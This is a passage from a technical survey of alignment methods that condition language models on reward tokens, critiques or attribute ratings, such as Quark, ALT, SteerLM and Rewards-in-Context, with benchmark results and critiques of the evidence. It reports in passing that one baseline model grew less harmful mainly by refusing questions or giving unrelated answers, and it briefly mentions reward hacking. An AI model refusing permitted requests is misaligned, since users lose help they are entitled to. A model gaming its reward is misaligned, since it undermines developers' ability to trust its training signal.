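| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 |

PPO and Quark both removed more than 90% of the toxic cases on the main test, and Quark's text stayed closer to GPT-2's in perplexity. Their toxicity rates differ by 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the random choice of prompts is unlikely to explain that difference, but variation between training runs might. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train with enough random seeds to give reliable error bars. They searched over the number of bands, $\beta$ and the sampling frequency for Quark, but describe no such search for PPO.

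The Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the human ratings are an important check. On the main prompts, raters judged Quark's output less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. These figures don't support Lu and colleagues' claim that raters found Quark less toxic than all the baselines. Quark did better on the writing prompts (15% against 8%). On the main prompts, raters also judged Quark's output more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO's more fluent in 18%.

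The sentiment test used the same model, with a classifier as the reward. When Lu and colleagues trained for positive text and gave the model negative prompts, 47% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with 43% for PPO and none for GPT-2. When they trained for negative text and used positive prompts, 28% of Quark's continuations were still positive, compared with 32% for PPO.

Quark was less successful against repetition in a smaller GPT-2 model. On a diversity score from 0 to 1, ordinary training reached 0.04, Quark reached 0.35, and unlikelihood training, which adds a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reached 0.61. Combining Quark with unlikelihood training gave 0.67, and raters scored the combination 3.87 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone. When a loss can penalize the unwanted property directly, as it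 can with repetition, adding a reward loop to that loss seems to work better than replacing it with one.

All of this evidence is from 2022 and comes from small models that continue text instead of following instructions. The PPO baseline had a KL penalty but no constraint on a separate cost. The results therefore suggest that reward tokens can match penalised reinforcement learning on a single objective, but they don't show whether the tokens can also keep a second quantity under a limit.

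### Which parts of the loop matter

Lu and colleagues tested variations of the loop on the toxicity task, using a validation set. Diversity here is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Source of new outputs | Bands used for training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
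| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model, top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no tokens | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The third row comes closest to conditioning on a fixed dataset, because every output in the pool comes from the original model. Its toxicity score is 0.291, compared with 0.527 for GPT-2 on the test prompts. Labels alone therefore appear to account for much of the improvement, though the two scores come from different sets of prompts. The loop then reduces toxicity to 0.194 and the probability of at least one toxic output from 0.183 to 0.035.

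Fresh samples alone don't produce this second improvement. When the current model generated the new outputs with randomly chosen reward tokens, training on them worked barely better than training on outputs from the original model. Sampling with the highest-reward token matters because it concentrates the new data where rewards are already high, giving the next round better examples.

Training only on the best band produced the lowest toxicity but considerably reduced fluency and variety. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of top outputs. The worse outputs therefore seem useful as training data, provided they carry their own reward tokens.

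The last row is harder to interpret. A token that is the same on every example carries no information, so the two runs that used only the best band should have had similar results. Instead, the run without tokens ended with more than twice the toxicity of the run with them. Lu and colleagues read this as evidence that control tokens help, but they don't explain why a constant token would make such a difference.

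The KL penalty had a small effect. Without it, average maximum toxicity was 0.192 instead of 0.194, and perplexity was 13.29 instead of 12.72. The common approximation of the penalty, which uses only the sampled tokens, was worse than no penalty on both measures, with 0.194 and 13.86. A larger $\beta$ made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. Using more bands had the opposite effect, because a narrower top band has a higher average reward. Sampling new outputs more often, with the number of training steps held fixed, also lowered toxicity.

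At every point in training, each better band's token produced less toxic text. But toxicity also fell over time for every token, including the worst band's. A reward token therefore indicates a rank within the current pool, not a fixed level of toxicity. This is enough for a developer who always requests the best band, but not for a user who wants a particular level.

### Phrases in place of tokens

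A new reward token has no meaning until the model is trained on it, whereas a phrase such as "slightly toxic" already means something to a pretrained model. Abadal Lloret and colleagues therefore use phrases in their version of the loop, ALT (alignment with textual feedback). In the simplest version, they sort outputs into five bands, as Quark does, but label the bands with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They also add a term to the loss that encourages varied output.

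On the same toxicity test, ALT reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.082, with a perplexity of 12.31. Quark's published figure was 0.196, but Google had updated the Perspective API since then. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the outputs of Quark's trained model, they got 0.148, a quarter lower with no change to the model. Their headline claim that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO probably overstates the difference, because it compares ALT's new score with PPO's old one. The comparison with the rescored Quark is fairer but still gives ALT an advantage, because ALT trained against the newer version of the API.

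The summarisation test gives a cleaner comparison, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained models with both methods themselves. They started from a 6-billion-parameter SFT model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model ranked the sampled summaries, and GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's summaries with those of a PPO-trained model.

| Model | Reward model score | GPT-4 win rate against PPO | Average length | Training prompts |
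|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.89 | – | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46 | 19,000 |

Quark beat PPO on the reward it was trained on but clearly lost when GPT-4 compared their summaries. GPT-4's bias toward longer text may explain part of this, since PPO's summaries were the longest. But ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and still tied with PPO's, so ALT's phrases do seem to have helped. The loop used about a sixth as many prompts as PPO, but the saving in data is smaller than this suggests because it sampled 96 summaries for each prompt, or nearly 200,000 per round.

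For dialogue, Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave each response one of four labels, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Over 20 rounds with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the number of responses in the top category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. The final model gave fewer harmful responses than one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and was nearly as helpful. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

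They also tried a baseline in the style of SteerLM, which wrote the same four judgements as numbers, so that "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". This model became less harmful mainly because it was less helpful, refusing questions or giving unrelated answers, and its perplexity became very large. One sample response repeats three times that the user's sister is not actually a person living in the world.

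That result is a reason for caution about numeric labels in this kind of loop, but it isn't a fair test of SteerLM. The original method labels responses with a model trained on human ratings and runs one long SFT pass over existing datasets, with at most one later stage of training on its own samples. The baseline trained on its own samples 20 times. Neither the baseline nor ALT used a KL penalty in this test to keep it near the starting model. ALT stayed close anyway, which suggests that the wording of a label can affect stability as well as accuracy.

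More detailed feedback didn't help. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short comment on each summary instead of choosing from a list, the reward model score after six rounds was 2.82, slightly below the SFT model's 2.89. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, which is the label noise described in the previous section.

### Critiques as labels

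Free-form feedback worked better with a stronger critic. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with critiques from GPT-5 nano. A typical positive critique describes an answer as accurate, clear and concise. Their target distribution is the one from Bayes' rule, with the critique as the label. Almost every critique is unique, so the one a user requests will rarely have appeared in training. Luo and colleagues rely on the model's knowledge of language to handle unfamiliar critiques, much as an image generator can combine familiar captions into a new scene.

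The model first trained on a fixed set of critiqued answers, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. In the loop that followed, the model answered new problems with a positive critique in its input, GPT-5 nano critiqued the answers, and the model trained on those answers with the new critiques as labels. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on correct answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

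| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% |
| Critiques, fixed data | 28.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Critiques, fixed data and then the loop | 38.7% |

Sampling and relabelling account for nearly all of the gain here, and they also made a large difference in Quark's ablations. Conditioning on fixed data did worse than discarding the incorrect answers. The final difference from GRPO is too small to matter, since changing only the number of training steps per round moved the result by 3.4 points.

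GRPO is also a harder baseline than PPO in one respect. Quark has the advantage over PPO of not needing a value network, but GRPO doesn't need one either, because it uses the group's average reward instead.

The training also relied on scores more than the title suggests. GPT-5 nano saw the reference answer when it judged correctness, and Luo and colleagues used its numerical scores to select the positive critiques. They did show that the feedback needn't be expert. The model scored only 2.5 points lower with critiques in the style of an ordinary user than with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer, though GPT-5 nano wrote both kinds.

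The label clearly affected the model's answers. On one benchmark, accuracy was 68.5% with a positive critique in the input and 17.1% with a negative one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. Learning to write bad answers on request did not prevent the model from writing good ones. However, the critiques affected more than the attributes they described. When a critique called the answer correct but mentioned superfluous code, the share of answers containing code rose from 23% to 74%, and accuracy fell to 53.9%.

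Some labels made the loop unstable. When the requested critiques included praise for concision, the model wrote shorter answers. GPT-5 nano generated critiques with similar praise for those answers, and training on them shortened the next round's answers further. Average length kept falling and the loss became erratic. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing critiques that mentioned length. This suggests that a supervised loss alone doesn't ensure stable training, because a model trained on its own outputs can still drift. The instability also affected length, which users often want to control.

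The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups ALT with the work of Luo and colleagues as the methods that keep the most information from feedback. It warns that models trained this way may follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones. An incorrect critique acts as a wrong label in these loops, so if a critic regularly praises confident mistakes, a model conditioned on praise will make more of them.

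### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines reward tokens with the kind of reinforcement learning that Quark was meant to replace. It trains models to complete tasks that need several calls to outside software, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because every attempt's reward equals the group average. After SFT on perfect demonstrations, a model often produces such groups because its attempts are nearly identical.

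Their remedy starts with SFT on both successful and failed attempts, each labelled with a high- or low-reward token. During GRPO, each attempt in a group then gets one of the two tokens at random. If a share $p$ of attempts get the high token and success rates under the two tokens differ by at least $\epsilon$, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of $G$ attempts is at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\, p(1-p)\, \epsilon^2.$$

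Random reward tokens made Quark worse, but they are useful here because GRPO lowers the probability of attempts that score below their group's average. A deliberate failure therefore makes the successes in its group more informative. Quark doesn't compare samples this way, so a poor sample mainly takes the place of a better one.

| Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
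|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successes | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| SFT on successes | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| SFT on labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| SFT on labelled successes and failures | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The labelled SFT produced the largest gain, before any tokens were used in reinforcement learning. Adding tokens in that second stage raised Qwen's success rate by another 11 points but had little effect on Llama. The percentages imply a test set of only 80 tasks, so Llama's improvement amounts to two tasks. Tokens also gave no benefit to models that had not learned their meaning during SFT.

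Zhong and colleagues use the high token at inference, as Quark does, but GRPO rewards success under either token, so further training also improves the model's behaviour under the low token. This makes the two tokens more useful for training than as a setting for users.

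## Rated attributes as user settings: SteerLM and HelpSteer

Quark's reward tokens place outputs on a single scale, and developers use only the top token at inference. SteerLM has a separate scale for each attribute, so a user can request a helpful answer with a humor rating of 9 or an equally helpful one with a humor rating of 0. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA presented it as a replacement for RLHF that needs only supervised training.

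### Training in four steps

The ratings came from Open Assistant, a dataset of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers scored each response on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven of them: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. They left out attributes such as hate speech, which they would always want at the minimum. They converted each score to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the numbers as text, for example `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`.

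The first step is to train an attribute prediction model. This is a language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and writes the ratings $a$ one token at a time. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid x, y, a_{<t}).$$

It does the job of a reward model but returns a list of ratings instead of one number.

In the second step, this model labels all the fine-tuning data with the most probable value for each rating. The data include Open Assistant itself, where the predictions replace the human ratings, and 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that records which of two responses people preferred but has no attribute ratings.

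Replacing human ratings with a model's predictions can reduce noise. Some Open Assistant raters misread the instructions or lacked the knowledge to judge an answer, and some gave full marks more readily than others. The prediction model's input doesn't identify the rater, so the model can't reproduce one person's strictness. It predicts best by learning the range of ratings that similar responses received. If most raters would give a joke a 7 for humor but the one who saw it gave it a 3, a well-trained model would probably still predict a 7. However, relabelling can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and the model adds errors of its own.

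The third step is attribute-conditioned SFT. A new copy of the base model learns to write the response with the ratings in its input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SteerLM}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t}).$$

The fourth step trains the language model on its own responses. Dong and colleagues list every combination of ratings in the training data that includes a quality of 9, pick combinations at random and sample several responses to each training prompt. The prediction model rates these responses, and the language model trains on them with the same loss. Each response is labeled with the ratings it received, so a response generated for quality 9 but rated 6 becomes an example of quality 6. Quark does the same with its reward tokens but repeats the process many times, whereas SteerLM does it once. ALT's SteerLM-style baseline, which repeated it 20 times, did badly.

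### The Vicuna test

Dong and colleagues compared SteerLM with other chat models on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts ranging from general knowledge to coding and role play. GPT-4 scored each model's response alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5, giving both a score from 1 to 10. The table shows the total scores over all prompts, averaged over the two orders of presenting the responses. SteerLM's quality and helpfulness attributes were set to 9 and all others to 0.

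| Model | Its total | ChatGPT 3.5's total | Ratio | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% | 1,906 |
| SteerLM 13B | 634 | 617.75 | 102.6% | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | 646.25 | 631.25 | 102.4% | 1,648 |
| LLaMA 30B RLHF | 612.75 | 650.25 | 94.2% | 1,219 |

SteerLM 43B scored 43 points more than LLaMA 30B RLHF, but the two had different base models and fine-tuning data, so the gap isn't good evidence that conditioning works better than RLHF. SteerLM's base model was NVIDIA's own and about 43% larger. The RLHF model was also a weak example of its method. Its Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses between all pairs of models, was 925, while an SFT model from the same LLaMA family was rated 935. Total scores also depend on the opponent. ChatGPT 3.5's total ranged from 617.75 to 665.25 across the comparison, a wider gap than the one between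 SteerLM and the RLHF model, so the ratios are a better guide.

SteerLM's responses were also the longest, and GPT-4 tends to favour long responses. Dong and colleagues therefore asked 12 volunteers with a university education and coding experience to rank responses without knowing which model wrote them. SteerLM 43B got an Elo rating of 1040, ahead of ChatGPT 3.5 at 981 and Guanaco at 977. Its 59-point lead over ChatGPT was about half its 116-point lead in GPT-4's evaluation, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The volunteers did not rate LLaMA 30B RLHF.

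The ablation is more informative about the method because every version uses the same 43B base model. Each row changes or adds one part of the training.

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| SFT on all of Open Assistant, no labels | 79.7% |
| With human ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| On the 3,400 responses with the highest quality rating | 98.1% |
| With predicted ratings as labels | 102.7% |
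| With HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| With the model's own samples (step four) | 104.2% |

Adding labels accounts for 16.5 of the 24.5 points gained. But the first row is an easy baseline, because its model was trained to imitate every bad response in the dataset. Most developers would remove those responses, and the third row suggests that doing so would have recovered much of the gain, since a model trained on only the best 3,400 responses did slightly better than one trained on everything with labels. Those responses all had the same quality rating, so the quality label no longer gave the model any information. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on the best responses without labels, so it doesn't show how much conditioning adds to filtering.

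Relabelling added 4.6 points, which supports the argument that it reduces noise. Step four added only half a point. That gain is larger than the 0.2-point variation Dong and colleagues saw when GPT-4 rescored the same responses, but they don't report how much the score varies between training runs.

### Changing toxicity and humor

The main attraction for users is that they can change a setting. Dong and colleagues tested toxicity by prompting with the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful responses from a model, then scoring the replies with the Perspective API.

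| Toxicity setting | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The average toxicity score rose with every increase in the setting, but not by much. At the maximum setting it was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and over half of the total increase came between settings 0 and 3. At setting 0, the replies were about as toxic as ChatGPT 3.5's, which scored 0.066. Raising the setting therefore made the replies more toxic, but the number chosen was a poor guide to how toxic they would be.

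The humor test used only two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at setting 9 but claimed not to know any at 6 or below. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low settings, and at 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth. At 9 it replied, "By spending it with you, of course!", which is funnier than a list but less useful. The humor setting can therefore also affect helpfulness, though two prompts are too few to show how often.

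A toxicity setting lets users make a model more toxic as well as less. Dong and colleagues accept this for game characters and for testing other systems, and suggest letting most users change only some of the attributes. The software around the model, rather than its training, would enforce this limit.

### HelpSteer's five attributes

Open Assistant's ratings were not ideal for making a model more useful. Humor, for instance, had a slightly negative correlation with quality. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, found that SteerLM models trained on these ratings could be inaccurate, incoherent or long-winded, and did poorly on tasks such as summarising a text. They built a new dataset in which around 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses to about 10,000 prompts, scoring each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table gives each attribute's correlation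 with helpfulness in this dataset and in its successor, HelpSteer2.

| Attribute | Meaning of a high rating | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Does what the user wanted | – | – |
| Correctness | Complete and free of factual errors | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear, consistent and not repetitive | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Uses language that takes expertise to write | 0.24 | 0.18 |
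| Verbosity | Long or detailed for what the prompt asked | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Verbosity depends on the question as well as the number of words. The rating guidelines count a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question as succinct, and an answer that restates the question and gives reasons as verbose. Rating verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality.

The correlations between attributes show which settings a user can expect to change independently. Verbosity has almost no linear relationship with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so the data contain both short and long helpful answers. Correctness and helpfulness are much harder to set separately because they nearly always go together. However, raters agreed less about verbosity and complexity, the attributes that users have most reason to adjust. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues report a final agreement of 0.55 for verbosity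 and 0.43 for complexity, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness.

Good ratings also turned out to be expensive. Dong and colleagues had argued that SteerLM's data would cost about a tenth as much as RLHF's, because people rate each response once instead of comparing it with several others. HelpSteer2 needed about 1,000 raters and at least three ratings per response, and discarded roughly half of all the ratings.

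Wang and colleagues simplified SteerLM for the first HelpSteer dataset. They dropped step four because it helped little, and replaced the attribute prediction model with a regression model, which outputs the ratings directly as numbers. They then trained Llama 2 70B and compared it with other versions of the same base model on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

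| Training | Data for labels or preferences | MT Bench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 6.29 | 1,024 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant and HelpSteer | 7.54 | 1,536 |
| RLHF (PPO) | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 7,168 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 2,048 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 1,024 |

Human raters agreed with the ranking, preferring SteerLM's response to the RLHF model's in 63% of comparisons. This is a better test than the comparison with Vicuna because the base model is the same, but SteerLM still had the advantage of a new dataset. When Wang and colleagues removed the HelpSteer attributes from the labels, SteerLM's score fell to 6.90, below RLHF and about level with DPO on Open Assistant. The HelpSteer ratings therefore seem to explain the lead. It is clearer that SteerLM needs less computation, since it used about a fifth as much as RLHF.

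Removing any one of the five attributes lowered the MT Bench score, and removing correctness lowered it the most. Removing helpfulness also made the model slightly more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues warn, based on this result, that training for helpfulness alone may make a model less truthful.

NVIDIA publicly released the model as *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, whose users can set creativity, complexity and verbosity to whole numbers from 0 to 4, according to its model card. In Wang and colleagues' demonstration, raising verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising complexity added only about 0.6 of a school grade to the reading level. The labels also included toxicity, but NVIDIA evidently didn't consider a toxicity setting of 0 sufficient protection. In the model card, it warns that the model may still give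 toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts, and recommends running it with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's separate safety software.

### SteerLM 2.0: checking outputs against the request

The original SteerLM never penalizes the model for missing the requested ratings. Attribute-conditioned SFT trains the model on existing responses and their ratings, without checking whether the responses it generates match the ratings requested. Step four rates the model's own responses, but only to relabel them, so a response that misses the requested ratings becomes a training example for the ratings it received.

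SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *HelpSteer2*, compares the model's responses with an explicit target. The target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, $P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$. A separate SFT model supplies $P(y \mid x)$, and the reward model supplies $P(a \mid x, y)$, the probability that a response has the requested ratings. Training minimises the KL divergence from this target to the new model $Q_\theta$:

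$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a,x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid a, x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)\big).$$

Ordinary SFT on labelled data would minimise the same quantity if the responses in the data followed the target distribution. In a typical SFT dataset they don't, because the data wasn't collected by sampling responses for every prompt and every combination of ratings.

The reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, so Wang and colleagues first turn that number into probabilities. They rescale the prediction to a value $r$ between 0 and 1 and assume that the true rating follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on that interval, with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. For a predicted rating of 3 out of 4, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points. A request for 4 is therefore less likely for that response, but still possible.

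Next, the original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt with the requested ratings in its input. Each response gets two weights:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}.$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for how likely the original model was to write each response. After the weights are scaled so that each set adds up to 1, $w'_i$ is the share that response $i$ should have among the samples, and $b'_i$ is the share it has under the current model. The gradient of the loss is approximately

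$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w'_i - b'_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x).$$

Suppose four responses have target shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The new model starts as a copy of $Q'$, so each response begins with a share of 0.25. Subtracting this from the targets gives differences of +0.35, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. Training raises the probability of the response that fits the request best and lowers the other three, most of all the one that fits worst. The updates shrink as the model's shares approach the targets. Ordinary SFT would have raised the probability of any response in its data, even if the model already wrote it too often.

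This correction has two limits. Each response's share is relative to the other samples, so if all of them miss the requested ratings, training still favours the closest one. The probability of a long response is also a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small differences between the models can multiply and give one response nearly all the weight.

The method is also more complicated than SteerLM. Wang and colleagues twice sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, for a total of 400,000 responses. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, *SteerLM 2.0*, every response needs a log-probability from the attribute prediction model, the SFT model and the original SteerLM model. Developers can calculate these in advance and store them with the data, so they don't have to generate text during the training run, as they would with PPO. They still have to train and run all the models.

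### Comparison with DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using the same base model, Llama 3 70B, and the same ratings from HelpSteer2. The SFT model in the first row was the starting point for DPO and PPO. It was trained on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. SteerLM used the same conversations after the reward model had labelled them. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

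| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

No method did best on all four tests. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT Bench, whose questions often contain several requirements. DPO did best on TruthfulQA and on Arena Hard, which consists largely of difficult coding problems, and PPO did best on the simpler requests in AlpacaEval. SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below plain SFT on everything except MT Bench, although the difference on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error. MT Bench is the least independent of the four tests because it was also used to choose which version of each model to keep. PPO lost the most accuracy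 on TruthfulQA, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted because its training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions.

This comparison suggests that conditioning can compete with DPO and PPO on general quality when the ratings are the same. It doesn't test whether SteerLM 2.0 solves the problem it was designed for. Wang and colleagues trained and evaluated it with one set of requested ratings: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They did not measure whether the responses had those ratings, or whether the model followed other requests more closely than the original SteerLM did.

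The same verbosity rating can mean different things in different datasets. The earlier HelpSteer model used 4 by default, but Wang and colleagues chose 2 with HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long on average. They got better results with this middling rating than with the maximum. A user who kept the old setting after an upgrade could get noticeably different answers.

Attribute labels helped more when the training data were worse. Adding them raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 on Open Assistant, which varies widely in quality. The original SteerLM gained only 0.21 on Daring Anteater, most of which came from strong models. Conditioning separates good responses from bad ones, so it helps less when a developer can generate good responses in bulk.

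### NVIDIA's later models

NVIDIA's researchers soon returned to reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise preferences to the same dataset and used them to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that needs no value network. REINFORCE raised the model's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, while PPO reached 58.6 and the best version of DPO 52.9. The comparison did not include a SteerLM model, so it doesn't show how well conditioning would have worked with the newer data.

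Ratings like SteerLM's remained in use for training reward models. Wang and colleagues found that a regression model trained on helpfulness alone was slightly more accurate than one trained on all five attributes. The two scored 93.0% and 92.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Their best reward model, at 94.1%, started from the helpfulness-only version and was then trained on the preferences. Regression models still had one advantage, which was that their scores stay close to the raters' 0–4 scale, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed rating. The best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no such fixed meaning.

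The company's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe training built around reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks at once, and RLHF. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the tasks together was more stable than training on them in stages, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has separate stages for tasks with checkable answers, software engineering and human feedback. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several specialised teacher models, which guide the main model's own responses token by token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) combines SFT, both kinds of reinforcement learning and this distillation for its larger model. None of these lists of stages includes attribute-conditioned SFT.

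Conditioning labels are still used, but now to control how much the model reasons before it answers. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes models that switch between ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning when the system prompt contains "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". Nemotron 3.5 Super has three modes: no reasoning, medium effort and regular reasoning. It first learned medium effort through SFT on examples from another model, Kimi K3, running at low effort. NVIDIA then used medium effort for about 4% of the prompts in reinforcement learning and adjusted the reward according to length. In this stage the reward depends on what the model writes when given the label, whereas the original SteerLM rated such responses only to relabel them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that medium effort uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than regular reasoning and lowers accuracy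 by about 9%.

Users can combine the two reasoning modes with a budget for reasoning tokens. NVIDIA trained the model to answer even when its reasoning stops early by cutting off the reasoning in some SFT examples at random points and keeping the original answers.

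## One model for many trade-offs between rewards

SteerLM users choose a rating for each attribute, but they may not know which combinations of ratings the model can achieve. For some prompts, no response is both very helpful and completely harmless. Weighting the attributes by importance is often easier, for example 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained models on several scores at once and derived a rule that turns such weights into scores to request. Other researchers condition the model directly on the weights and train it with reinforcement learning.

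### Weighted sums and rewarded soups

The usual way to train for several rewards at once is to add them up. With reward models $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that sum to 1, developers use PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Each set of weights needs its own training run and produces its own model. Ideally, these models lie along the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A user whose preferred weights fall between two runs has to settle for one of the two models.

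A method called rewarded soups needs only one training run per reward. Developers train a separate model for each reward and then average the models' parameters using the user's weights for the rewards, so that $\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$. They can do this for any set of weights without more training, but the averaged model isn't guaranteed to be as good as one trained for those weights, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments it was consistently worse.

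### Training with several scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) needs only one model. Yang and colleagues score every response in a dataset with each reward model, rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write the scores into the prompt to one decimal place. They then run SFT on all the responses, good and bad. Adding another reward takes one more round of scoring and a few more tokens in each prompt.

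When two rewards conflict, few responses in the dataset score highly on both. A second stage therefore generates new data near the front:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each one, request the maximum score on every reward except one, and a random score on the remaining reward.
2. Generate a response with these scores in the prompt and score it with the reward models.
3. Drop the response if it is at or below the 0.7 quantile on every reward. The 0.7 quantile is the score that separates the bottom 70% of responses from the top 30%.
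4. Continue SFT on the remaining responses, labelled with the scores they actually received, along with some responses from the original data that pass the same filter.

SteerLM's own sampling step requested combinations of ratings that already occurred in its data, whereas RiC requests combinations that are rare or missing.

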